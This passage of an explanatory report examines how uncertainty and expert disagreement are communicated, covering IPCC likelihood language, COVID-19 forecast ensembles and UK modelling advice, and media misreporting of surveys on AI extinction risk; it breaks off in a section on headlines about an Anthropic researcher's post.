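Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) explain how to rate confidence in a finding in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. A team of authors rates the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then rates the agreement as low, medium or high. The team uses both ratings to choose a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high". There is no formula for this step, and the level of confidence is not a probability.

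If confidence is high and the evidence allows it, the team can also state how likely an outcome is:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The likelihood categories overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". When authors know enough to give a narrower range or a full probability distribution, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they give it instead of using one of the phrases.

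When evidence is limited and agreement is low, an assessment team should report only those two ratings. It should not write "about as likely as not" to mean that nobody knows, because that phrase describes a real toss-up.

The confidence scale is worse at distinguishing such cases. A finding with limited evidence and high agreement could get "medium confidence", and so could one with robust evidence and low agreement. Scientists need more data in the first case, but in the second they need to find out why the studies conflict. The authors have to explain their rating in the full chapter, but people who read only the summary won't see that explanation.

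Unlike agreement in a survey, "agreement" in an IPCC report describes how well the published evidence fits together, in the authors' judgment. The rating doesn't show whether the authors were unanimous. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down a private assessment before the discussion, as in the IDEA protocol, but IPCC reports don't publish those assessments.

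Authors sometimes use both scales in one sentence, which can be hard to interpret. The 2013 report said it was "very unlikely (medium confidence)" that climate sensitivity, a measure of how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide, was above 6°C. "Very unlikely" means a chance of at most 10%, but if that judgment deserves only medium confidence, a reader can't tell how far above 10% the chance might be. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* reports criticism that authors applied the rules inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remain unclear.

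The panel appears to be keeping the 2010 rules for its seventh assessment, now in preparation. The background paper for its February 2026 workshop on methods still refers authors to them. The paper also describes GRADE, a system that rates bodies of evidence by five criteria, such as the risk of bias and how much the results vary, and calls such systems complementary to the IPCC's own. But the panel hasn't endorsed the paper and could still change the rules.

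### How readers understand the words

A shared vocabulary is only useful if readers know what the words mean. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested this in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the 2007 report, some of them slightly altered. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability that the authors had in mind. Some saw only the words, and others could open the IPCC's table of meanings with a click. A third set of volunteers saw a numerical range next to each phrase. The median estimates were:

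| Phrase | IPCC's meaning | No numbers in the sentence | Range next to the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentences gave no numbers, the median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". When a range appeared next to the phrase, the median for "very unlikely" was still 17%, well above the top of that range. Half of the sentences with these two phrases contained a double negative, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue" to become more frequent, which may have confused people. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase, so double negatives probably don't explain much of the error.

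Access to the table of meanings made little difference. The volunteers also gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the authors could have meant. For "very likely", only 3% of those without the table gave two probabilities within the IPCC's range, compared with 6% of those who could open it.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports a larger study covering 24 countries and 17 languages. In every sample, people took the IPCC's probability phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Fordham University's summary, the vast majority read "very likely" as around 70%.

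*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) draws on almost 11,000 valid responses. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase raised the share of estimates that matched the IPCC's meaning from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". That is a large improvement for such a simple change, although about two-thirds of the estimates still did not match.

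The definitions may be partly at fault. Budescu describes a test in which researchers moved the boundaries between phrases to fit the way Americans use them. About 40% of answers from Australia and Britain matched the new boundaries, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. But boundaries that suit English speakers may not suit everyone. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's meanings than British readers' were, and also varied more.

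Words help a committee because members who disagree about a number can all accept the same phrase. Two authors who privately think 70% and 95% can both sign a sentence that says "likely". This compromise may be necessary to finish a report, but it hides their disagreement. Budescu, Broomell and Por suspected that readers often differed over the meaning of a phrase by more than the authors had differed over the science. In their experiment, a quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70% in a context where the researchers doubted that any author had meant a probability that low.

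### A range without a best estimate

Climate sensitivity is how much the world would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. The IPCC's 2007 report gave a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C and a best estimate of about 3°C. The 2013 report widened the range to between 1.5°C and 4.5°C and gave no best estimate because, according to a footnote in its summary, the lines of evidence and the studies did not agree on a value. Estimates based on the warming since the nineteenth century tended to be lower than those from climate models.

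Leaving out the best estimate avoided a false consensus. But the midpoint of the range was still 3°C, so a reader who wanted a single number could easily treat that as the best estimate.

The 2021 report restored the best estimate of 3°C and narrowed the likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C. By then, researchers had explained much of the conflict. The pattern of ocean warming in recent decades had temporarily held down the global average, so estimates from the historical record were too low. Scientists had also learned more about clouds, and a large review in 2020 had combined evidence from physical processes, the historical record and ancient climates. Some of the newest climate models gave values above 5°C, but the report didn't simply average the models, because they could be checked against the other evidence.

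The experts therefore had better reasons to agree in 2021 than in 2013. If the 2013 report had given 3°C as a compromise, its figure would have matched the one in 2021, but readers would not have known there was a conflict to investigate.

### Ice sheets outside the range

The 2007 report projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimeters by the end of the century. Most of the projected rise came from water expanding as it warms. RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, gives the best estimates for the warmest scenario as 28 centimeters from expansion, 12 from glaciers and minus 3 from the balance of snowfall and melting on the ice sheets. The last figure is negative because the IPCC expected Antarctica to gain more ice from snowfall than Greenland would lose.

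Ice sheets also lose ice when their glaciers slide into the sea, and in parts of Greenland and Antarctica this flow had recently sped up. Models could not yet reproduce the change. The published range was calculated on the assumption that the extra flow seen between 1993 and 2003 would continue at the same rate, raising sea level by up to 0.7 millimeters a year, or at most 7 centimeters over a century. It did not include any further acceleration.

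Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) criticized this choice in *The Limits of Consensus*, which Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* quotes at length. They objected that the new range was narrower than the one in the previous report (2001) and had a lower upper end. Yet recent observations had made the ice sheets look less predictable. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five meters, and the summary did not mention it. Oppenheimer and colleagues presumed that the summary's authors left it out because they could not agree on a figure.

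They thought this often resulted from the drive for consensus. A committee can agree on what its models include, so its numbers tend to omit any process the models lack. They compared the case with early forecasts of damage to the ozone layer. Most researchers had dismissed certain chemical reactions, and nearly all the models omitted them. Then in 1985 scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, and those reactions turned out to be the cause.

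Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the group that wrote the 2007 report, and several colleagues called parts of this criticism misleading in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They pointed to the summary's warnings, including one that larger rises could not be ruled out. In *Response* (2008), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues answered that readers notice numbers in a prominent table and often ignore the qualifications. People were already quoting 59 centimeters as the maximum without a caveat.

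Solomon and her colleagues were right that the report disclosed the gap, but Oppenheimer and his colleagues had the better argument about what readers would remember. Similarly, many retellings of the 5% figure from the 2023 survey of AI researchers left out the spread of answers, even though the paper showed it. The IPCC also faced a difficulty, because a number without a credible model behind it could have misled people too. Oppenheimer and his colleagues suggested asking experts for their judgments instead.

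In a 2019 study, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked 22 ice-sheet specialists for probability distributions and weighted the answers with Cooke's classical model. For about 5°C of warming, the combined result gave a one-in-twenty chance that the sea would rise by more than about 2.4 meters by 2100.

In 2021, the IPCC drew on that study and a model of collapsing ice cliffs. For very high emissions, it gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 meters of sea level rise by 2100. It separately said that a rise approaching 2 meters "cannot be ruled out", and labeled this a low-confidence projection. The main chart showed this possibility as a dashed line above the shaded ranges.

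Showing a poorly understood danger as a dashed line on a chart is much better than leaving it to a written caveat, because anyone who copies the chart will copy the line too. But readers may take "low confidence" to mean "improbable", when it means that the authors don't trust anyone's estimate of the probability. Someone planning a sea wall also has no agreed probability to set against the cost. The IPCC now gives such risks more space, and its chapter list for the next physical science report includes a chapter on abrupt changes, tipping points and unlikely events with large effects (IPCC, 2026).

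### Experts side by side

In 1995, Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 American climate scientists at length, asked each for a full probability distribution for climate sensitivity and other quantities, and printed the answers side by side. Most of the distributions for climate sensitivity were wide and overlapped, but one scientist was nearly certain that the value was below 1°C. An average of the 16 would have had a small bump at the low end, and readers could not have told that it came from a single confident dissenter.

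Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues, including Morgan and Keith, interviewed 14 leading climate scientists for a study published in 2010. Ten of them gave more than a 17% chance that climate sensitivity was above 4.5°C, the top of the IPCC's likely range in 2007. If a likely range covers 66% of the probability and the rest is split evenly, the chance of a value above the range is 17%. Most of these experts therefore considered high values more probable than the IPCC's collective statement implied. A panel of 14 can't establish that climate scientists in general agreed with them, but only individual answers could have revealed the difference.

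Elmar Kriegler and colleagues (2009) asked 43 scientists about five possible tipping points, including the loss of the Greenland ice sheet and the dieback of the Amazon rainforest. Each expert could give a range of probabilities, such as 10% to 40%, if they couldn't justify a single number. The researchers showed the individual ranges but also calculated a cautious joint figure. They put the chance of triggering at least one of the five at 56% or more if warming exceeded 4°C above the level of 2000.

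### The case against combining

Keith objected to pooling in a 1996 essay, *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* He argued that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If 15 scientists of 16 accept one theory, the other theory doesn't have a one-in-16 chance of being true. The 15 may all have learned from the same few studies, or the sixteenth may be wrong. Averaging expert judgments with equal weights treats the number of experts who hold a view as if it were evidence for that view.

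He recommended working through the decision separately with each expert's estimate. In the earlier example, five experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 0.05%, all five estimates support it and their disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If it is worth taking only above 10%, two estimates support it and three don't. An official then knows that her decision depends on which experts she believes, and she can ask what would settle that question. With only the arithmetic mean of 23.2%, she would go ahead without knowing that three of the five estimates were too low to justify the precaution.

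Morgan made a similar case in a 2014 review of expert elicitation. He objected most to combining judgments when experts disagree about how the world works, because the average then describes a world none of them believes in. He accepted that combining judgments can be reasonable when experts share a basic understanding and differ only modestly.

Defenders of pooling reply that somebody always combines the judgments in the end. An engineer with 14 distributions must still choose one height for a city's sea wall. She may pick the middle by eye, follow the most famous expert or choose whichever answer fits the budget. If she uses a published formula, others can at least check how she combined the judgments, and the same method applies to the next decision.

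This is a strong reply when the user needs one number, but it doesn't justify withholding the individual answers. When the panel is small, researchers can easily print both. The reply also works less well when every expert's numbers lead to the same decision, since nobody then has to combine them. But showing answers side by side gives each expert equal space, so a panel chosen to represent every school of thought can create false balance. Readers therefore need to know how the researchers picked the experts.

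### What carries over to AI

An AI panel could already rate evidence and agreement separately, as the IPCC does. For the probability of human extinction, it would probably have to write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no likelihood. That would accurately describe the estimates so far and keep a misleading 5% out of headlines, but it would give officials little help in deciding how much to spend on prevention. The IPCC's 2021 treatment of ice sheets is a more useful model because it lets a panel show a severe outcome outside the main range, together with the weak evidence for it.

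The likelihood words are poorly suited to estimates of extinction risk from AI. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and their median for 2030 was 0.0001%. Both would be "exceptionally unlikely", although the first is 3,800 times the second. The AI experts' 3% for 2100 would be "very unlikely", a phrase that the Illinois volunteers took to mean about 33% when the sentence contained no numbers. Readers might not make the same mistake about extinction, since Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that people interpret these words differently when the consequences seem more serious. A panel on AI would do better to print numbers, with enough decimal places to distinguish the estimates.

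The largest difference between the two fields is how much evidence and theory their experts share. Climate scientists share the laws of physics, more than a century of temperature records and evidence from ancient climates, and even their rival models have many equations in common. When their estimates of climate sensitivity conflicted in 2013, they found much of the reason in the ocean data. AI researchers share measurements of what AI systems can do, which may settle some disputes about the speed of progress. But they have no comparable record of how systems far more capable than people behave, and no accepted model for estimating the probability of catastrophe from capability. The debate in the persuasion tournament may have changed so little because neither side could produce an observation that the other had to accept.

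Climate assessments can also be slow and still be useful. An IPCC report can take three to four years to produce. On that timetable, an AI assessment published at the end of 2026 would have begun between late 2022 and late 2023, well before AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

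## How epidemic forecasts are combined and reported

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health officials needed new forecasts every week. Dozens of teams produced them, often with very different results, and within a few weeks anyone could see which forecasts had been accurate. Epidemic forecasters have therefore been able to test ways of combining forecasts. They have also made some well-documented mistakes in presenting forecasts to the public.

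### The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. Universities, companies, government agencies and a few individuals sent it forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

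Every team gave 23 quantiles for each place and week. A quantile is a value that the outcome has a stated chance of not exceeding. If a team's 5% quantile for deaths in California next week was 80, the team saw a 5% chance of 80 deaths or fewer. The quantiles ran from 1% to 99%, so they covered almost everything a team considered possible. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave only three points on a probability curve for each milestone, and a single probability for extinction.

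Each week the hub merged the forecasts into one, called an ensemble, which the CDC used in its public statements. At first the hub took the mean at each quantile level, so the ensemble's 5% quantile was the mean of the teams' 5% quantiles. In late July 2020 it switched to the median. Evan Ray and colleagues, who studied methods for the hub, explained in 2023 that some forecasts were occasionally far from the reported data, and that such forecasts affect a median much less than a mean.

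*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. Two of the models were the hub's own: the ensemble and a simple baseline, whose middle forecast was always the previous week's number of deaths. The scoring rule rewards narrow ranges but penalizes outcomes that fall outside them. For example, a 50% range of 40 to 60 deaths receives 20 points for its width. If 30 people die, the range misses by 10 deaths, and the rule adds four points for each, for a total of 60. The full score combines the results for all of a forecast's ranges, and lower is better.

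The ensemble's error was 39% lower than the baseline's, and the best single model's was 37% lower. Nine other models did no better than the baseline. The ensemble's main advantage was reliability. It gave the best forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time, and only the ensemble beat the baseline in every location. A health department that had to pick one model in spring 2020 could not have known which would forecast well.

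The ensemble's ranges were also about the right width. Its 95% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time, and its 50% ranges did so 53% of the time. The individual models' 95% ranges contained the outcome between 31% and 93% of the time, depending on the model, and most models were overconfident.

All the models had trouble when the epidemic changed direction. They tended to predict too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, fewer than 80% of outcomes fell within the ensemble's 95% ranges. But Cramer and colleagues warn against judging models only on such periods. That would reward a model that predicts a dramatic change every week, because its false alarms wouldn't count against it.

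Deaths were also easier to forecast than cases, because people usually die weeks after they test positive. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* reports on a similar hub covering 32 countries. Its ensemble beat at least three-quarters of the individual models in 30 countries for deaths, but in only 22 for cases. Its case forecasts also became more overconfident at longer time horizons.

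From February 2021 the US hub ran a second ensemble that gave more weight to models that had performed better, according to *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. The weights improved forecasts of deaths, where the same models tended to stay accurate, but worked less well for cases, where a model's accuracy changed from week to week. The CDC has kept to a simpler approach for influenza. In the 2024–25 season it combined forecasts from about 30 partners without weighting them by past performance, according to *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (2026). *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (January 2026) calls ensembles the "gold standard" for forecasts that support public health.

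*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews two studies that compared combined human forecasts of COVID-19 with model forecasts. The human forecasts tended to do better on cases, but the ensemble of models did better on deaths.

### Two ways to average forecasts

The hub combined values at each quantile level. The main alternative, the linear pool, averages the probabilities. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) explain how different the results can be in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*.

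Suppose one model forecasts 100 deaths next week and another forecasts 300. Both forecasts are bell curves with a standard deviation of 20. The first model's 95% range is 61 to 139, and the second's is 261 to 339. Quantile averaging takes the midpoint of the two lower ends and the midpoint of the two upper ends, which gives 161 to 239. The combined forecast is a bell curve around 200, as narrow as the originals. But under either model, the chance that deaths will fall in that range is only about 0.1%.

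The linear pool gives each model half the total probability and keeps both peaks. Its variance is the average of the models' variances (400) plus the variance of their means (10,000), so its standard deviation is the square root of 10,400, or about 102.

| | Quantile averaging | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 200 | 200 |
| Standard deviation | 20 | 102 |
| 95% range | 161–239 | 67–333 |
| Chance of more than 250 deaths | 0.6% | 50% |

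Officials in a city whose mortuaries could handle 250 deaths a week would feel safe if given the first forecast, but would start preparing at once if given the second.

Howerton and colleagues base the choice of rule on why the models differ. Quantile averaging is right if each model is an imperfect attempt at the same forecast and the differences are random errors that ought to cancel. For example, the two teams might have used the same equations but fitted them to slightly different data. The linear pool is right if the models describe different possible futures. For example, one team might assume that a new variant of the virus will take over and the other that it won't. Averaging their quantiles would then produce a forecast in which the variant partly takes over, which neither team expects.

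The choice matters little when models nearly agree. If they forecast 190 and 210 instead, the standard deviation is 20 with quantile averaging and 22 with the linear pool. Which method is better also depends on how wide the models' own ranges are. If those ranges already have the right width, a linear pool of differing models will be too wide. If they are too narrow, as most were for COVID-19 deaths, the linear pool's extra width can correct the overconfidence.

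Even the linear pool's range, 67 to 333, doesn't show that the pooled forecast has two peaks, with only a 2% chance that deaths fall between 140 and 260. The hub's median can hide a disagreement completely. If a third model gave exactly the same forecast as the one that predicted 300 deaths, the median at every level would match that forecast, and the model that predicted 100 would have no effect.

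Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone can be combined by averaging either probabilities or quantiles. AI Impacts averaged its respondents' probability curves, which is a linear pool, so the combined curve preserves their disagreement, although the headline year of 2047 doesn't show it. A p(doom) is a single probability, so it has no quantiles to average.

### One agreed range for the UK

Britain combined its models too, but published the result as an agreed view. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) was the government's main source of scientific advice during the pandemic. Its role was to give a "cross-disciplinary consensus view", according to Hallett (2025) in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, a report of the public inquiry she chairs. SAGE's modelling subgroup, SPI-M, gathered estimates of the reproduction number, R, the average number of people an infected person infects.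 An epidemic grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below.

SPI-M merged the estimates of R into one range. *Sixty-sixth SAGE meeting on COVID-19* (2020), the minutes for November 5, 2020, puts R for the UK at 1.1 to 1.3. Even a range this narrow covers very different growth rates. If each round of infection takes about five days, cases double in 36 days when R is 1.1 and in 13 days when it is 1.3.

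In 2022, Thomas Maishman and colleagues described how to combine the models' estimates using a random-effects meta-analysis, a technique medical researchers use to combine clinical trials. It assumes that the estimates are scattered around an average, measures the scatter and calculates a confidence interval for the average. The usual version gives more weight to estimates with smaller margins of error. Maishman and colleagues preferred equal weights, because a model may have a small margin of error only because its makers left out some sources of uncertainty.

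Weighting the models equally made the range wider, but it was still a confidence interval for an average. *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R* (Manley, Park and colleagues, 2024) lists contributors from eight universities and the UK Health Security Agency. If eight groups estimated R at 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and so on up to 1.5, the 95% confidence interval for the average would be about 1.0 to 1.3, ignoring each group's own margin of error. A minister given that interval would see a stable or growing epidemic and would not learn that two of the eight groups thought it was shrinking.

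SPI-M's technical papers charted the groups' separate estimates, and the government later released many of them, but the weekly figure given to the public was the merged range. Rishi Sunak, who was chancellor in 2020, complained to The Spectator in 2022 that SAGE's minutes left out dissent. He said a Treasury official who listened to the meetings would tell him when many of those present had disagreed with a conclusion. SAGE's defenders answer that "consensus" meant a fair summary of the evidence, including its uncertainty, and many participants told the inquiry that the debates were robust. Hallett also reports that Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, said they could explain any disagreement between them to ministers. Both sides may be right, since scientists can argue freely in a meeting and still publish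 a range that doesn't show how they disagreed.

The merged range also described the recent past. Graeme Ackland, whose Edinburgh group was one of the contributors, developed a faster method based on reported cases. Ackland, Ackland and colleagues (2022) found in *Fitting the reproduction number from UK coronavirus case data* that this method gave results comparable to the official ones, but two weeks sooner. An epidemic at the top of the November range would have doubled in that time.

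For the number of new infections, the government once printed the agreed range beside two large surveys that tested random samples of people. UK government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference* (2020) gives these figures for daily infections in England in late October:

| Source | Data up to | New infections a day |
|---|---|---|
| Office for National Statistics survey | October 23 | 38,500–79,200 |
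| REACT-1 survey | October 25 | 86,300–105,800 |
| SPI-M's agreed range | October 27 | 50,000–63,000 |

The lowest figure from REACT-1 was 37% above the highest in SPI-M's agreed range. The dates don't explain the gap, since SPI-M's data were the latest and should have given higher figures in a growing epidemic. Anyone who saw only SPI-M's range would have thought scientists knew the number to within about 13,000.

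### The 4,000-deaths slide

Those slides accompanied the October 31, 2020 press conference where Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a second lockdown for England. Another slide showed four modelling groups' curves for daily deaths over the winter "if no changes in policy or behaviour". The highest curve, from Public Health England and the University of Cambridge, rose above 4,000 deaths a day, about four times the April peak. The curves were labelled in capitals as scenarios, "not predictions or forecasts", but people remembered the 4,000 figure.

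The curves in the briefing were about three weeks old. In *SAGE models overestimation of deaths*, Howdon and Heneghan (2020) used software to read each group's projection for November 1 from the curves. The highest curve showed about 1,000 deaths, Imperial College London's 486, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's 266 and Warwick's 234. The actual figure was just over 200. The BBC report *Covid: Regulator criticises data used to justify lockdown* adds that the team behind the highest curve had already produced a lower estimate, which the briefing didn't use.

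The curves came from work on a "reasonable worst case", a deliberately pessimistic scenario that hospitals and other services use for planning. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College explained in Science Media Centre's *expert comment about one of the graphs shown* that the groups had assumed an R of 1.3 to 1.5 and that the regional restrictions then in force would have little effect. When MPs questioned Vallance on November 3, he said that the curves were "not a consensus". Asked whether SAGE had an agreed projection, he answered, "For the six weeks, yes; beyond that, no" (Science and Technology Committee, *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks*, 2020).

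BBC's *Covid: Johnson says Covid statistics 'irrefutable' amid new row* reports that officials found an error even in the agreed six-week projections and cut the upper figure on one chart from 1,500 deaths a day by December 8 to 1,010.

On November 5, the Office for Statistics Regulation, the official watchdog, criticized the government in *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* for publishing the sources for the slides three days late and for not sharing the data and assumptions behind the reasonable worst case. It wanted governments to publish a model's results, methods and main assumptions whenever they refer to the model in public. Its head, Ed Humpherson, wrote to Vallance in *Transparency of data related to COVID-19* that such gaps had the "potential to confuse the public and undermine confidence". In *Transparency of data and information related to COVID-19*, Vallance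 (2020) agreed that timely publication mattered and said that SAGE had already released over 400 items. He added that his office did not own the data, which sometimes caused delays.

The case for a lockdown was strong without the 4,000 figure, and including such a weak number on the slide damaged that case. Whitty told the MPs that much of his advice rested on what had already happened. The number of COVID-19 patients in England's hospitals had grown from 536 on September 7 to more than 10,000, doubling about every two weeks.

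The slide also shows that printing every model's result is not enough to inform people. The four curves made the disagreement visible, as critics of pooling would want, but they presented a model that was already wrong by a factor of almost five as the equal of one that was nearly right. A line showing actual deaths up to that day would have let viewers judge the models for themselves.

### How well experts' own ranges held

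Early in the COVID-19 pandemic there were few models to combine, so researchers asked experts. McAndrew and Reich ran 13 surveys of American disease modellers between February and May 2020 and combined the answers in a linear pool (*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2022).

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 experts in Britain, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public for *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021). Everyone made four predictions about the pandemic's impact by the end of the year. For each, they gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer. If people judged their uncertainty well, about three-quarters of the ranges should have contained it.

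The experts forecast much better than the public but were still far too confident. Their ranges contained the answer 44% of the time, compared with 12% for the public and 16% for the members of the public who were best with numbers. The median expert expected 30,000 deaths in the UK and the median member of the public expected 25,000, while the true number was about 75,000.

They also mostly erred in the same direction. Pooling cancels errors only when some people guess too high and others too low, so taking the median of 140 experts' answers did not help here. However, all four questions concerned one pandemic, so a single misjudgment about its course could have caused errors in several answers.

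### Scenario hubs

Two teams can disagree about deaths because they understand the disease differently or because they expect different government policies. The US hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible policy, but most teams in practice assumed a particular one. Here is an invented example in which two models forecast deaths under two policies:

| | Restrictions stay | Restrictions end |
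|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 200 |
| Model B | 300 | 600 |

If the first team assumes that restrictions will end and the second that they will stay, they publish forecasts of 200 and 300 and seem to agree fairly well. The full table shows that their forecasts differ threefold under the same restrictions, because they disagree about the disease. It also shows that both expect deaths to double if restrictions end, which is what an official deciding about restrictions most needs to know.

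Scenario hubs produce such tables by giving every team the same assumptions. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub typically set four scenarios by combining two versions of one factor, such as vaccine uptake, with two versions of another, such as a new variant. It trimmed the extremes and then combined the results with a linear pool, which preserved much of the disagreement between models. In Britain, the modelling subgroup SPI-M-O (2020) similarly showed in late October what hospital admissions would be if current trends continued and if strict measures began on November 2 or November 9.

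*Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* describes an early exercise in which several teams modelled the same reopening plans for an American county. The median forecast for the peak number of hospital patients was similar whether workplaces stayed closed or reopened two weeks after cases peaked. But if the county had 200 hospital beds, the chance of running out was 11% with workplaces closed and 34% with them reopened. A summary that gave only medians would have hidden this threefold difference in risk. Any single model would also have understated the uncertainty, since most covered less than half of the spread in the combined results.

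The drawback of scenarios is that they are hard to score. England went into lockdown on November 5, 2020, so no one can know how many people would have died that winter without the lockdown. The conditional forecasts of AI catastrophe under slow and rapid progress have the same problem, because at most one of those futures will happen.

### Forecasting without weekly outcomes

Cramer and colleagues could score a COVID-19 model on as many as 17,006 outcomes in a year and a half. From those scores, they learned that the ensemble was reliable, most teams were overconfident, and forecasts failed at turning points. AI catastrophe has no such series of outcomes, so the COVID-19 ensemble's success is poor evidence that a median of p(doom) estimates is accurate.

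AI forecasters could apply the hub's methods to quantities they can check often, such as test scores or companies' spending on computers. This would show them who is good at short-term forecasts of AI progress, but not whose estimates of catastrophe to trust. Even for epidemics, error grows as forecasts extend further ahead, and a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100 extends almost 4,000 weeks. Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. For the two teams that regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead in all 50 states, the error at 20 weeks was about three to four times the error at one week.

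## How the numbers change in news, open letters and chatbot answers

Most people learn about expert views on AI catastrophe from a headline, a list of famous names, an open letter or a chatbot's answer, and never see the survey paper or the forecaster's original post. These versions often give a different number, outcome or deadline from the original, or attribute the view to different people. Some of the changes make the danger look larger and others smaller.

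### "Half of AI researchers"

In 2023 several prominent people repeated the claim that half of AI researchers saw a 10% chance of AI killing us all. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a fact-check for the website Warp News, Sundin names three of them: the physicist Max Tegmark, the technology critic Tristan Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

The claim goes back to a survey that AI Impacts ran in the summer of 2022. The team wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). Only some of them got a question about extinction, which came in two versions. The claim rests on the version about humans failing to control AI, which 162 people answered. Their median answer was 10%, so at least 81 of them gave 10% or more.

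A random sample of 162 has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is good enough for "about half", so the small number isn't a serious problem by itself. On the survey's five-outcome question, which was not limited to a small group, 48% gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance.

The retelling also turned the 17% who replied into "AI researchers" in general, and replaced "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" with death. The other version of the question, about AI causing extinction or disempowerment in any way, had a median of 5%, so someone could have written that half of AI researchers put the risk at 5% or less. The popular version mentioned only the worried half and left out the quarter of respondents who gave the "extremely bad" outcome a probability of zero. Including both would have shown readers that researchers disagreed.

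Sundin goes too far in saying the claim "isn't true". It would have been accurate to say that about half of those who answered put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more.

### A probability mistaken for a share of people

Coverage of the next survey made the opposite error. The news site Decrypt reported that only about 5% of researchers saw a high chance of extinction. Grace had warned against this misreading of the median on the AI Impacts blog seven months before the survey began, pointing out that it sounds much less alarming than the correct one.

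Decrypt's sentence happens to be nearly true if "high" means above 70%, because about 5% of respondents gave a probability in that range. But 47% put it at 10% or more, which few of Decrypt's readers would have guessed.

Gizmodo made the same survey sound milder in two places. About half of the optimists had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but Gizmodo wrote that they saw a "non-zero" possibility. That suggests the other half answered zero, when they could have given any chance below 5%. In a photo caption, Gizmodo wrote that "some researchers" gave extinction through loss of control at least a 10% chance, when 51% did.

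The median can be reported correctly in one short sentence, so brevity doesn't explain these errors. Scientific American did so in an article highly critical of the survey, writing that half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more.

### One post and its headlines

On September 8, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied in support that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and then added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces both posts.

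The first sentence is about a group that Hubinger doesn't define, and it contains no probability. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could agree that AI "could" kill everyone. The second gives Hubinger's own estimate, a chance of more than 10% by about September 2036. That is a lower limit, so it fits both 11% and 90%. The post doesn't show that his colleagues share this estimate.

The full headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* included the speaker, the number and the deadline. Other outlets lost at least one of them:

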